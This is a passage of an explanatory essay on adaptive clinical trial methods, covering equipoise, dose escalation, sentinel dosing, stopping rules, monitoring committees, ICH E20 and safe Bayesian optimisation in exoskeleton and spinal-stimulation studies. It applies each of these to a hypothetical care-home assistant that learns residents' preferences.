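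Analysts can correct for drift, for example by holding the patients' outcomes fixed, rerunning the random assignment thousands of times by computer, and counting how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. The one-in-22 figure for the Michigan babies comes from the same reasoning. Robertson and colleagues say that such tests keep false alarms under control but can lose a lot of statistical power. They also argue that drift must exceed 25 percentage points before it seriously distorts the methods that favour patients, and that few researchers have measured how often this happens.

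Finally, researchers can adapt the odds of receiving each treatment only if results arrive while patients are still enrolling. In the Michigan trial, each baby's outcome was known within days, but the median wait in the trials Wilson and colleagues reviewed was 56 days. Researchers can use an earlier sign of success instead, as the fluoxetine trial did, but the odds then follow that sign even when it is misleading. *Response-adaptive randomization with imperfect intermediate endpoints* (2026) addresses this problem, and calls adapting the odds controversial even when the main outcome arrives quickly.

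The right balance depends partly on how many people will use the answer, as does the size of the care home's test. Robertson and colleagues point out that a trial for a rare childhood cancer may include a large share of all patients, so participants' welfare counts for much more there than in a trial for coronary artery disease. The balance also depends on the number of treatments. With three or more, adaptive odds can sometimes improve both the trial's power and the patients' results, because they move people away from several poor options at once. Some simulations with four or five treatments showed the opposite, but they tested only Thompson sampling and its variants.

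### Do uneven odds break equipoise?

Charles Fried introduced the idea of equipoise in the 1970s, meaning an individual investigator's uncertainty about which treatment is better. The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman objected in 1987 that this standard would stop most trials too soon, because a few early results are enough to sway one person's opinion. His version, clinical equipoise, requires honest disagreement among experts, which can last much longer.

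Opponents of response-adaptive randomisation argue that uneven odds of assignment show that equipoise has gone. If a trial gives A to 70 per cent of patients because A looks better, the other 30 per cent get the treatment that looks worse on the results so far. London also reports Saxman's complaint that the method is unfair because patients who enter early bear more of the risk than those who enter late.

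London answers by treating the odds of being assigned a treatment as the share of experts who would prescribe it. If 70 of 100 competent, fully informed doctors would prescribe A and 30 would prescribe B, a patient who sees one of them at random has a 70 per cent chance of A. A doctor who sincerely believes that B is best for her does not wrong her by prescribing it. As results come in, some doctors change their minds, and the odds change accordingly. B can stay in the trial as long as a reasonable minority of experts would still choose it.

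London admits that somebody has to decide when a minority opinion stops being reasonable, which is a problem for fixed trials too. Another problem is that real algorithms don't set the odds by how many doctors favour each treatment. In Michigan the urn's odds had reached 11 to 1 after ten babies, while the doctors at Harvard still thought the question was open. London's argument would have allowed those odds because some experts still favoured conventional care, but the odds did not reflect how expert opinion had changed.

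The dispute resumed in August 2026. In *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*, Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) argued that researchers should have to justify any design, fixed or adaptive, by the value of its evidence, the harm it spares participants and its use of scarce resources. In a commentary, the statistician Colin Begg called response-adaptive randomisation "explicitly unethical". Baas, Pin and colleagues replied in *Rejoinder* (2026) that Begg assumes a medical community in perfect 50/50 uncertainty, and that equipoise has never required this.

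They give three reasons. Experts can disagree even when none of them is unsure. Opinion is rarely split evenly, even on the day a trial begins. And requiring an even split would forbid researchers to randomise patients to a treatment that 40 per cent of experts favour. The rejoinder argues that if those experts may give the treatment to their own patients outright, a trial may give it with some probability.

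That last argument is hard to rebut, but it shows only that uneven odds are permissible, not that they are better than equal odds. London says that each design must still be judged on its performance. If a trial leaves experts as divided as before, its participants have taken risks for very little, even if every assignment was defensible.

Kimmelman (2026), in *New oncology trial designs and equipoise*, sees equipoise as a way to get the most useful information from each patient enrolled. On this view, a trial should start when expert opinion is split roughly evenly and end once it has settled. He was responding to *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, in which Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026) argue that equipoise becomes harder to apply when a trial changes as its data accumulate. They want reviewers to use other ethical tests alongside it.

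### From patients to preferences

Thompson sampling is already very popular in machine learning, and an assistant could easily use it to assign night routines to successive residents, with each resident's reaction changing the odds for the next. The assistant could also use the safeguards from medical trials. A burn-in would stop the first two or three residents' reactions from deciding the result, and a minimum share for each routine would keep the comparison going.

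The method's weaknesses would carry over too. Sleep data arrive the next morning, while falls are rare, so a week of quiet nights could greatly raise the odds of assigning residents to routine B before anyone had fallen. If the assistant moved residents to B as winter coughs and colds were ending, it would credit B with the resulting improvement in sleep. Saxman's complaint would apply to the first residents to try B, who would take the largest risk for the benefit of later residents.

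The assumption that one option is best for everyone does not carry over to residents' preferences. The urn and Thompson sampling are both designed to find a single best option, which made sense for ECMO because every parent wanted the baby to live. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of residents prefer B, 40 per cent prefer A, and each resident's reaction shows whether she got the routine she prefers. Because B would succeed more often, Thompson sampling would end up giving it to almost everyone. That would satisfy about 60 residents in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Testing more residents would make the assistant more certain about B but would not help the 40 who prefer A.

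Some medical trials partly address this by setting different odds of receiving each treatment for different kinds of patient. Two programmes of cancer trials, BATTLE and I-SPY 2, set the odds by biomarker, and 23 per cent of the trials on Wilson and colleagues' list adapt them by subgroup. The care home could likewise keep separate odds for residents who have fallen before and for light sleepers. This leaves fewer people to learn from in each group. It also works only if something in the records predicts what a resident wants, and two women of the same age with the same history of falls may want opposite things.

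Equipoise needs adjusting for the same reason. Under London's test, the home could try a routine on a resident only if some competent carer would choose it for her. This would rule out reckless options, but the carers' expertise is in falls, and the resident knows more than they do about what she values. If she has said she wants somebody to look in on her at night, nurses' disagreement about which routine is better on average does not justify trying routine B on her.

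Unlike the ECMO doctors, the home can give the same person both options. Doctors call this an n-of-1 trial when they compare treatments within a single patient. Each resident could spend a week on each routine and keep the one she preferred, so the assistant would learn her preference rather than the average resident's. But every resident would spend a week on the routine she likes less, even if she could have said at the start which one that was.

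## How do trials limit harm while they run?

Giving every resident a week on each routine is acceptable only if both routines are safe enough to try for that long. When researchers first give a new drug to people, they don't know what dose is safe, so they start very low and raise the dose in steps, watching for serious side effects at each one. Much of the theory behind this method, called dose escalation, comes from cancer trials, where doctors accept some toxicity because the patients are very ill and too low a dose would not help them.

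### Raising the dose in steps

Under the traditional 3+3 rule, doctors treat three patients at the same dose and wait, often for about a month, to see whether anyone has a side effect too severe to accept.

1. If none of the three does, the next three patients get the next dose up.
2. If one does, three more patients get the same dose. The trial moves up only if all three of them are fine.
3. Otherwise escalation stops, and the dose below normally becomes the "maximum tolerated dose".

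Suppose a dose is toxic to 30 per cent of people. The chance that all three patients are fine is 0.7³, or 0.343. The chance that exactly one is harmed is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.441, and the next three are then all fine with probability 0.343. The chance of escalating past this dose is therefore

0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343 ≈ 0.49

Many cancer trials are looking for a dose that is toxic to about 30 per cent of patients, but at that dose the rule's decision on whether to escalate is little better than a coin toss. If a dose harms half of all patients, the rule would still escalate past it 17 per cent of the time. One reason is that each decision is based on at most six patients and doesn't use results from other doses.

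In 1990 John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method, which uses every patient's result to estimate the toxicity of every dose. Before the trial, doctors guess the share of patients s that each dose would harm. A common version of the method then assumes that the true share is

p = s^θ

where θ is a single unknown number. If θ is 1, the guesses are right. If it is below 1, every dose is more toxic than the doctors thought, and if it is above 1, every dose is less toxic. A real trial considers a continuous range of values, but three are enough to show how it works:

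| Dose | Toxicity if θ = ½ | If θ = 1 (the guess) | If θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 45% | 20% | 4% |
| 4 | 55% | 30% | 9% |

Suppose the three values of θ are equally likely at the start. Three patients take dose 1 and three take dose 2, all without harm. Three more take dose 3, and two of them are harmed. By Bayes' rule, the chance that θ is ½ is then 44 per cent, and the average estimate of dose 3's toxicity is 30 per cent. That is the target, so the basic method would give dose 3 to the next patient, despite a 44 per cent chance that it harms nearly half of those who take it.

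Later versions add an overdose limit, such as a ban on any dose with more than a 25 per cent chance of harming over a third of patients. This rules out dose 3 for now, so the next patients get dose 2. If three of them are fine, the chance that dose 3 is too toxic falls to just under 25 per cent and the trial can return to it, whereas the 3+3 rule would have ended escalation permanently.

In simulations, continual reassessment usually finds the right dose more often than the 3+3 rule and treats more patients near it. But it needs a statistician throughout, and poor initial guesses can skew its early dose choices. *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further move to the Bayesian optimal interval design, which is simpler to run. It compares the share of patients harmed at the current dose with two fixed cut-offs. For a target of 30 per cent, the trial raises the dose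 if the share is at most 23.6 per cent and lowers it if the share is at least 35.8 per cent.

Tang and colleagues explain that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now wants early cancer trials to look for the dose with the best balance of benefit and safety, instead of the highest dose that patients can tolerate.

The care home's assistant could escalate by lengthening the gap between night checks from two hours to three, then four, and only then relying on the sensor alone. Escalation requires steps that can be ordered from mild to severe, so that a safe result at one step is a reason to try the next. Gaps between checks can probably be ordered this way by the risk that a resident lies undiscovered after a fall. If the assistant also changed the lighting and the number of carers, no single order would cover all the combinations. Trials of drug combinations have the same problem. Algorithms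 that search within a safe region need a related assumption, that similar actions have similar effects.

Preferences may not follow the same order as risk. A resident might like either frequent checks, because they reassure her, or no checks, because they let her sleep, but dislike a four-hour gap that does neither. If the assistant lengthened the gap until residents complained, it would find the longest gap they tolerate rather than the one they like best. This is the same mistake as looking for the highest tolerable dose when patients need the best one.

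### One volunteer first

Starting with a low dose limits harm only if researchers correctly estimate what is low. On 13 March 2006, at a research unit in London's Northwick Park Hospital, six healthy men received the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells and was meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The dose was a five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated, but human immune cells reacted far more strongly than the monkeys' had.

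Staff gave the men the drug about ten minutes apart. Within about 90 minutes all six were having a violent immune reaction, and within a day they were critically ill, with several organs failing. All survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. If the staff had dosed one man and waited two hours, they would probably have spared the other five. A British government inquiry recommended that researchers dose volunteers one at a time in first trials of new drugs, waiting long enough after each dose to see any reaction. Researchers call the first volunteer a sentinel.

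Using a sentinel limits how many people an unexpected effect can harm, but the sentinel still takes the full risk. The method would have limited the harm from TGN1412 because the drug quickly harmed everyone who took it. If a drug harmed one person in ten, the sentinel would be unharmed nine times out of ten. The care home could likewise try routine B on one resident before moving a whole corridor, but this would only catch problems that are common and that appear during the wait. An incompatible sensor might show up on the first night, but a fall might not happen for months.

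A preference learner might also misjudge how long to wait. Tang and colleagues gave five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, the details of 617 early cancer trials and asked them to choose a design using an expert decision tree. The models made more errors on whether side effects would appear late compared with the pace of enrolment than on all the other questions combined. The answer key reflects one group's expert rules, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, but the result is a reason to have a person set the waiting time.

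### When should a trial stop early?

Once a trial is larger, researchers want to check the results as they accumulate, so that they can stop if one treatment is clearly better. But each check is another chance to be fooled by luck. A test at the 5 per cent level finds a difference between two equally good treatments 5 per cent of the time. If researchers test at that level on five evenly spaced occasions and stop at the first positive result, they get a false alarm about 14 per cent of the time. (With five separate sets of patients it would be 23 per cent, but each look here includes the patients from the earlier ones.)

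Statisticians therefore set a stricter threshold for each look. In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold every time, which is about 1.6 per cent for five looks. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts at about five in a million and relaxes to about 4.1 per cent at the last look. Both methods keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5 per cent.

Suppose about half of all patients recover, and each look adds 20 patients to each of two groups. The table gives roughly how many more recoveries one group needs than the other for the trial to stop:

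| Patients per group | Testing at 5% every time | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| 40 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| 60 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| 80 | 13 | 16 | 15 |
| 100 | 14 | 18 | 15 |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires the same lead at every look. A lead of 15 is almost impossible among the first 20 patients in each group, so the trial rarely stops then, but the final test is nearly as easy to pass as in a trial with no early looks. Pocock's boundary stops the trial sooner when a treatment is much better, which spares more participants the worse one. However, a final lead of 16 is not enough under Pocock's boundary, though it would be in a trial with no early looks.

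Early stopping has other drawbacks. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, notes that trials stopped early for benefit tend to overestimate the benefit, because they stop when the data happen to look extreme. They also provide less information about safety. The draft therefore says a trial should have "highly persuasive results" before it stops for benefit, and enough patients and follow-up by the first interim analysis to judge the risks.

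Software makes it very easy to test data repeatedly. If the care home's assistant tested its data at the 5 per cent level every night for 50 nights, it would have about a 32 per cent chance of finding a difference between two routines that residents liked equally. It needs a boundary that allows for all the tests it will run.

### Stopping for harm

Trials often need less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. In the Women's Health Initiative, an American study, researchers gave 16,608 women past menopause either combined hormone therapy or a placebo. Using O'Brien and Fleming's method, they set the stopping boundaries at an overall significance level of 2.5 per cent for benefit and 5 per cent for an increase in breast cancer. In 2002, after an average of 5.2 years of a planned 8.5, the breast cancer results crossed their boundary. A combined index of the main outcomes also suggested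 that the therapy was doing more harm than good, and the researchers stopped that part of the study. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) uses this trial as an example of a stop that was planned rather than improvised.

Trials require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, partly because the two mistakes have different consequences. If researchers wrongly stop for benefit, doctors may give a useless drug to many thousands of patients. When they wrongly stop for harm, patients lose a drug that might have helped, but they still have the usual care, and another trial can test the drug again. Proving harm beyond doubt would also mean injuring more participants. And stopping for harm cannot make an ineffective drug look effective, so it doesn't use up any of the 5 per cent allowance for false findings of benefit.

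The argument is weaker when the treatment is for a fatal disease and nothing else works. If the Michigan doctors had abandoned ECMO, the lung treatment for newborns, after one early death, more babies might have died.

Trying a new night routine, B, is closer to the ordinary case, since the home can go back to routine A. Suppose one resident in 20 falls in a normal week, and ten residents try B for a week. If B were no more dangerous than A, a rule that stops the test after two falls would give a false alarm 9 per cent of the time. If B tripled the risk, the rule would stop the test 46 per cent of the time. Waiting for a third fall would cut false alarms to about 1 per cent, but would detect the tripled risk only 18 per cent of the time. Stopping after two falls is better here, because a false alarm only means going back to A and perhaps trying again later. But even this rule would miss a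 tripled risk more than half the time, so a week with fewer than two falls is weak evidence that B is safe.

A stopping rule also works only if the harm appears early enough. It cannot prevent an illness that begins after the trial has ended, for example.

### Who sees the results?

In many large trials, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the accumulating data to apply these rules. Its members are outside experts, usually doctors and a statistician, who can see which group got which treatment and how each group is doing. Under the draft guideline, people with this access should have no conflict of interest, no other role in the trial and no job with the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial). The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

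The investigators who treat the patients should not see how the groups compare while the trial is running. If they heard halfway through that a drug looked weak, they might enrol fewer patients, let more of them drop out, or judge their symptoms differently. These reactions would make the final result unreliable, even though the early one may only be due to chance, and FDA warns that no analysis can correct for them. Even in trials where everyone knows who is getting which drug, the draft strongly recommends hiding the running totals for each group.

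A change to the trial can reveal the results. If the plan calls for more patients when the benefit looks smaller, anyone who knows the rule and the new number of patients can work out the benefit so far. The draft suggests allowing only a few possible sizes, so that each one fits a wide range of results, or keeping the exact rule in a confidential document. Hospitals might hear only that the trial still needs more patients.

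This secrecy also keeps the investigators uncertain, so they can more easily keep randomising with a clear conscience. Someone who thinks a doctor must offer each patient whatever looks best today could object that the committee now faces the doctor's dilemma instead. The reply is that the committee can weigh a doubtful early lead calmly and must act once the lead is clear.

A preference learner both sees every result and decides what to do to the next person. In the care home, the nearest equivalent to a committee would be a nurse from elsewhere who reviews the results on fixed dates and can end the test. She would need the original records of falls and complaints, because a summary by the assistant could leave out problems it had failed to recognise. The carers would still respond to each incident but would not see the running comparison, because seeing it might affect what they wrote down.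 This assumes that the nurse is independent and that her decision takes effect at once.

### Changes planned in advance

The draft guideline, E20, comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and industry agree on common standards. It mainly requires the advance planning that defines an adaptive trial. Before the first participant enrols, the plan must state the number and timing of early looks at the data, the kind of change each could lead to, the rule for deciding whether to make it, the statistical methods, and the steps for keeping results confidential. Researchers should keep the changes few and simple, and show why an adaptive design suits the question better than the alternatives, including a fixed design.

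Planning matters because the chance of a false alarm depends on what the researchers would have done if the data had come out differently. Nobody can calculate that chance unless the researchers wrote down a rule in advance. If they change the size of a trial based on the benefit so far, then analyse the data as though the size had been fixed, the rate of false alarms can more than double.

A trial's plan can be flexible. Suppose two doses of a drug work equally well halfway through a trial, but the higher one has an unexpected side effect. The draft recommends statistical methods that remain valid if the committee departs from the planned rule and picks the lower dose. For the same reason, it favors letting the committee override rules for stopping a hopeless trial.

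The drug industry likes the idea of a common guideline but objects to the extra work. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that European industry groups think the draft requires more justification for adaptive trials than for fixed ones. The complaint is consistent with Baas and colleagues' argument that fixed designs need justifying too. But an adaptive trial can go wrong in more ways, and some of the extra paperwork addresses those risks.

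ICH endorsed the draft E20 guideline in June 2025, and the FDA published it that September, marked "Not for implementation". The only guideline text ICH finalised at its June 2026 meeting was an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). GMP Publishing's *ICH* reports that the November 2026 meeting adopted a guideline on drug stability "among other things", but does not mention E20. There is so far no confirmation that E20 is final.

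A preference learner could follow the same principle if its developers decided before the test which routines it may try, in what order, on whom, and what results would make it stop. They would also have to keep the software from changing during the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the AI model's version fixed during a study, since an update partway through would give later participants a different treatment. An assistant that learns from residents every night can still have a fixed learning rule, but its developers should simulate what that rule could lead the assistant to do before they use it with residents.

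A plan written in advance covers only the outcomes that the planners thought to watch. A plan that covers falls and sleep has no rule for a resident who starts wandering into her neighbour's room at night, so the nurse must be free to end the test for a reason that isn't in the plan.

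## What happens when algorithms test preferences on people's bodies?

Some preference learners already run enacted queries on people. The clearest cases involve exoskeletons, motorised frames that help people walk. The wearer walks with one setting, then another, and says which felt better. Describing the settings would be of little use, because hardly anyone knows how a 12-centimetre step in a motorised frame feels compared with a 15-centimetre one.

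### Choosing the next step

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, tested an algorithm called CoSpar on three able-bodied people wearing Atalante, an exoskeleton that moves both legs for the wearer. CoSpar could choose only from a library of stable gaits that engineers had already computed. In the main experiment, it chose from 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres.

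CoSpar estimates how much the wearer would like each gait, using a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model which assumes that similar settings tend to have similar results, so if she likes a 12-centimetre step, its estimate for 13 centimetres also rises. Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm draws one possible set of scores for all 15 gaits at random. Sets that fit the wearer's earlier answers better have a higher chance of being drawn.
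2. The wearer walks with the gait that scores highest in that draw, for as long as she needs to judge it.
3. She says whether she liked it more or less than the previous one, and can ask for a longer or shorter step.
4. The algorithm updates its estimates.

This is Thompson sampling again, with gaits in place of medical treatments, so the wearer spends most of her time on gaits she is likely to enjoy and occasionally tries an unfamiliar one. If she asks for a longer step, CoSpar records that she prefers a gait one or two centimetres longer than the one she just tried. In simulations, such suggestions always sped up learning.

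After 20 trials, each person walked with the gaits that the model scored best, average and worst, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three people's rankings matched the model's, which would happen by chance about one time in 216. But the three gaits were far apart in the model's scores, so the test shows that CoSpar could distinguish good gaits from bad ones but doesn't show that it had found the best one.

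Two later studies used hip exoskeletons, which are lighter and add a push to the wearer's own stride. The algorithms adjusted the strength and timing of the push. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) gave people 20 seconds on each setting, with five seconds of unassisted walking in between. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a full round of comparisons and checks took about 21 minutes.

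| Study | Wearers | Features adjusted | Length of search | Result of the later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues | 3 | 1 (2 in extra tests with one wearer) | 20 trials | Rankings matched the model for all three |
| Ramella and colleagues | 8 | 6 | 12 comparisons | Most people kept to their choice, but the check failed for four when the push built up faster or slower |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 6 | 20 comparisons | People preferred the chosen setting to a random one 90.7% of the time |

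Beating a random setting is a fairly easy test. Liu and colleagues found that people picked the random setting more often when it resembled the chosen one, so some of the misses may have been near-ties. They also report that walking with the preferred settings used about 15 per cent less energy than walking without the exoskeleton. That result comes from two or three people, and it doesn't show that the preferred settings save more energy than other settings.

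Both teams limited what the algorithm could try. Ramella and colleagues capped the push at 8 newton metres to keep it comfortable, although the motors can deliver 32. Such limits protect the wearer, but the setting she would like best may lie outside them. All eight of Ramella's participants ended up with a backward push on the thigh that peaked close to the earliest time allowed, so some may have preferred an even earlier peak. The pattern could also come from the model, which assumed that liking rises or falls in a straight line with each feature. That assumption tends to place the preferred setting at an end of the range.

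Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) wanted to map a wearer's preferences across many gaits, which meant trying some that she might dislike. She labels each gait, for example as bad, neutral or good, and their algorithm, *ROIAL*, learns from the labels to avoid the region where gaits feel unsafe or uncomfortable. The researchers considered an occasional bad gait tolerable. But in simulations, a cautious version that tried fewer bad gaits predicted preferences among the others about as well as an unrestricted version. Avoiding unpleasant settings may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly when the goal is just to learn how people rank the rest.

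The wearers in all four studies were able-bodied. Atalante's intended users include people with paralysis, who may be unable to catch themselves if they stumble, or to feel that a gait is straining a joint. The results provide little evidence about how safe the same queries would be for them.

### Growing a safe region

When a bad setting could do real harm, the learner needs a way to rule it out before anyone tries it. Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods that model the results so far, often with a Gaussian process, and use the model to choose the next test. In its safe version, the algorithm tries only settings that the model predicts are safe, even on a pessimistic reading. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, developed a method of this kind called StageOpt:

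1. Doctors supply at least one setting that they already know is safe.
2. A Gaussian process predicts how safe every other setting is, with an error band that is narrow near tested settings and widens further away.
3. The algorithm treats a new setting as safe only if the lower edge of the band shows that it clears a threshold.
4. Among the safe settings whose results could extend the safe region, it tests the one it is least sure about.
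5. Once the region stops growing, it searches inside it for the setting that works best. Comparisons are enough for this step.

Suppose a patient rates the comfort of an electrical current from 0 to 10, and anything below 5 counts as unsafe. Doctors are confident that comfort never changes by more than 2 points per milliamp. If L is that limit and x is a tested setting, the algorithm accepts a new setting x′ when

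(lower bound at x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ threshold

After a test at 2 milliamps, the lower bound at that current is 8. Since 8 − 2 × 1.5 = 5, the algorithm may go up to 3.5 milliamps. If the lower bound at 3.5 turns out to be 6, it may go only another half milliamp, to 4. The method resembles dose escalation, but it sets its own step sizes and can adjust several features at once.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every setting the algorithm tries is safe. The proof assumes that the safety function changes no faster than L (Lipschitz continuity) and that its overall shape is no more irregular than the Gaussian process allows (a bounded norm in the model's reproducing kernel Hilbert space). If safety instead changes abruptly, so that the current is comfortable up to 3 milliamps but causes a violent cramp at 3.1, the algorithm would wrongly accept 3.5, and tests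 at 2 milliamps could not reveal the problem.

L is also hard to estimate in practice. Sui and colleagues describe a variant that doesn't need L and uses only the lower edge of the band, but this makes the result depend even more on the model being right. In the care home, lengthening the gap between night checks from two hours to three is probably a smooth change, but replacing the checks with a sensor may not be, because the sensor can fail in ways that a carer doesn't.

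Starting from safe settings also limits what StageOpt can find. It will never reach the best safe setting if unsafe settings lie in between.

### Stimulating the spinal cord

Doctors can help some people with spinal injuries regain movement by implanting electrodes over the spinal cord that send electrical pulses to the nerves. Finding the right pulses for each patient is difficult. *Correlational Dueling Bandits with Application to Clinical Treatment in Large Decision Spaces* (Sui, Yue and Burdick, 2017) describes a study of paralysed patients learning to stand, with about 43 million possible settings. An algorithm chose the settings, the patient tried to stand under each, and clinicians judged which attempt went better. Testing every setting would have been impossible, so the algorithm also used each judgment to update its estimates for settings with similar electric fields.

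The answers in that study were the clinicians' judgements of how well the patient stood. The patient presumably wanted to stand, so these judgements may be a good guide to the patient's preferences, but they would not show whether a setting that worked well felt awful.

The StageOpt team clinically tested the algorithm on one patient, who was paralysed in all four limbs and was practising hand grip. The patient completed 564 trials over 10 weeks. StageOpt chose the pattern of active electrodes, while the researchers searched a narrow range of pulse strengths and frequencies. The algorithm never tried an unsafe pattern. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region, and after about 400 its patterns worked better than the best one the physicians had found.

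No unsafe patterns in 564 trials is a good record, but even if the trials were independent, it is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 190. The evidence about grip is weaker. StageOpt assumes that the patient's response to a setting stays the same, and Sui and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores any recovery. Ten weeks of practice might have strengthened the patient's grip, which would make the later patterns look better than the earlier ones. Sui and colleagues also don't report who supervised the trial or who could refuse a setting.

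In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) tried a bolder method on a patient with paralysed legs. When an algorithm has many features to adjust, each test can show the safety of only a tiny share of the possible settings, so a cautious method may barely expand its safe region. Their algorithm therefore accepts a setting if the upper edge of the error band is above the threshold, which means the setting might be safe.

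The study began with 132 settings that therapists commonly use. Over the next month the patient had 504 more trials. The algorithm chose 441 of them and the therapist chose the rest. Therapists supervised them all. The patient sat relaxed in a wheelchair during each 0.8-second pulse train. The patient and the therapists then scored how safe it had been, and the algorithm used their score in its next choice. Wei and colleagues do not say whether the patient or a therapist could refuse a setting before the current came on.

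The algorithm searched for settings that would activate one muscle group at a time, and it improved on the starting settings for seven of the eight groups. Three of its settings were rated unsafe. They caused large leg movements but no pain or injury.

The mathematical guarantee explains very little of this safety record. With the error band that Wei and colleagues report using in all their experiments, the theory guarantees only that each chosen setting has at least a 2.3 per cent chance of being safe. In a simulation that met all the method's assumptions, about 19 per cent of the settings tested were unsafe. The rate in the patient was much lower, at three in 441, probably more because the researchers allowed only electrode arrangements that fitted clinical experience than because of the guarantee. They warn that the method may make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem.

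### What the patients preferred

Wei's algorithm searched for settings that improved a measurement of muscle activity, and nobody asked the patient which setting was better. *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease* (Louie, Petrucci and colleagues, 2021) shows why that can matter. The study involved two people who already had electrodes in their brains to treat Parkinson's disease. A robotic handle measured forearm stiffness while an algorithm searched for the pulse frequency that reduced it most. After each change, the patients also said whether they preferred the new frequency or the previous one.

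The algorithm's best choice for reducing stiffness was the highest frequency each patient could tolerate. But the patients' answers suggested they preferred 70 to 110 pulses per second, about the lowest range that gave nearly all of the relief. Higher frequencies may have had side effects that the handle could not measure. Two patients are too few to show that this is common, but an algorithm that measured only stiffness would have given both a setting they liked less.

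A clinician changed the frequency by hand each time and watched for side effects. Even so, the tests were hard on the patients, who had gone without their Parkinson's medication for at least 16 hours so the handle could measure the effect of the stimulation alone.

### Small effects near dangerous edges

People wearing an exoskeleton can often feel the difference between two settings immediately. Brain stimulation usually has subtler effects, and a person's results vary a lot from one trial to the next. Researchers compare the size of an effect with this variation using Cohen's d, the average difference between two conditions divided by the usual spread of results. If d is 0.2, a single trial on the better setting will give a better result than a single trial on the worse one only about 56 per cent of the time.

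Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, reviewed 42 studies of brain stimulation and drugs and found that about a third had effect sizes (d) below 0.2. They then simulated patients whose stimulation varied in strength and pulse length, with 1,200 trials for each patient. When d was above 0.3, all the standard methods they tested found settings that gave over 80 per cent of the possible benefit. The best method reached 70 per cent when d was 0.2, but only 22 per cent when d was 0.1.

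The methods failed largely because they spent too many trials at the edges of the permitted range. Settings at an edge have tested neighbours only on the inside, so the Gaussian process's estimates stay most uncertain there, and an algorithm that picks settings to gain information keeps going back to them. In this case, some edges gave almost no stimulation, which doesn't help patients, and another was the safety limit, where harmful side effects start. When the effects are small, the algorithm takes much longer to find a promising region and leave the edges.

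A standard active learner in the care home could make the same mistake. Its estimates would be least certain for the longest gap between checks, and it might keep testing that gap because the results looked informative.

Dastin-van Rijn and Widge corrected the problem by changing the Gaussian process so that the algorithm calculates no information gain from testing settings at the edges. They also stretched the map of settings so that the curved safety limit became one of those edges. When d was 0.1, the best corrected method found 70 per cent of the possible benefit instead of 22 per cent.

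The simulation probably overstates how well the correction works, because the simulated patients got no benefit at the edges, as the corrected model assumes. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge acknowledge that the correction would miss the best setting if it lay on an edge. They also gave the algorithm the true safety limit in advance. An algorithm that isn't given this limit has to test close to it, as StageOpt does on purpose, because only tests near the border can extend the safe region.

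### When nobody is in the room

An algorithm can also run enacted queries while people go about their lives. In the Oralytics trial, which began in 2023, an online learning algorithm decided when to prompt people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. It learned from how they brushed afterwards, which is evidence of which prompts work but only indirect evidence of which ones people like.

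No therapist was there to notice a fault, so the researchers monitored the software while it ran and gave it fallback rules for when part of the system failed. An unwanted prompt does little harm, but a failure can be hard to spot. Someone who gets no prompt can't tell whether the algorithm withheld it or the server was down. If the records don't show the difference either, the algorithm could learn from an outage as if it were a decision not to send a prompt.

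### What made these tests acceptable?

Much of the protection in the exoskeleton and stimulation studies came from how people set up the tests. They kept each exposure short and could undo it by changing the setting. They also started from options they had good reason to think safe, such as the computed gaits or the therapists' usual settings. In several studies, someone could end a trial that was going badly. CoSpar's wearers decided when to stop each walk, and Louie's clinician controlled every change of frequency.

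A stop button is useful only if the person has time to press it. Nobody can react in time to stop a bad pulse train that lasts 0.8 seconds, so only its short duration and the settings chosen beforehand can protect the patient. Changing the setting back relieves discomfort but does not heal an injury.

Short tests also teach the learner less. A push at the hip that feels good for 20 seconds may be tiring after an hour, and none of these studies shows that people's choices would hold for a day's walking. The problem is worse in the care home, where a resident needs several nights to judge a routine and can't stop the test while she is asleep.

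## What happens when AI developers learn from live users?

The people who tried the exoskeletons knew they were in an experiment, and they said which setting they preferred. Someone using a chatbot may not know that the company is testing a new version on her, or that it treats her next visit as evidence that she prefers that version. Most of these experiments are A/B tests, the online form of a randomised trial.

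### How a live comparison works

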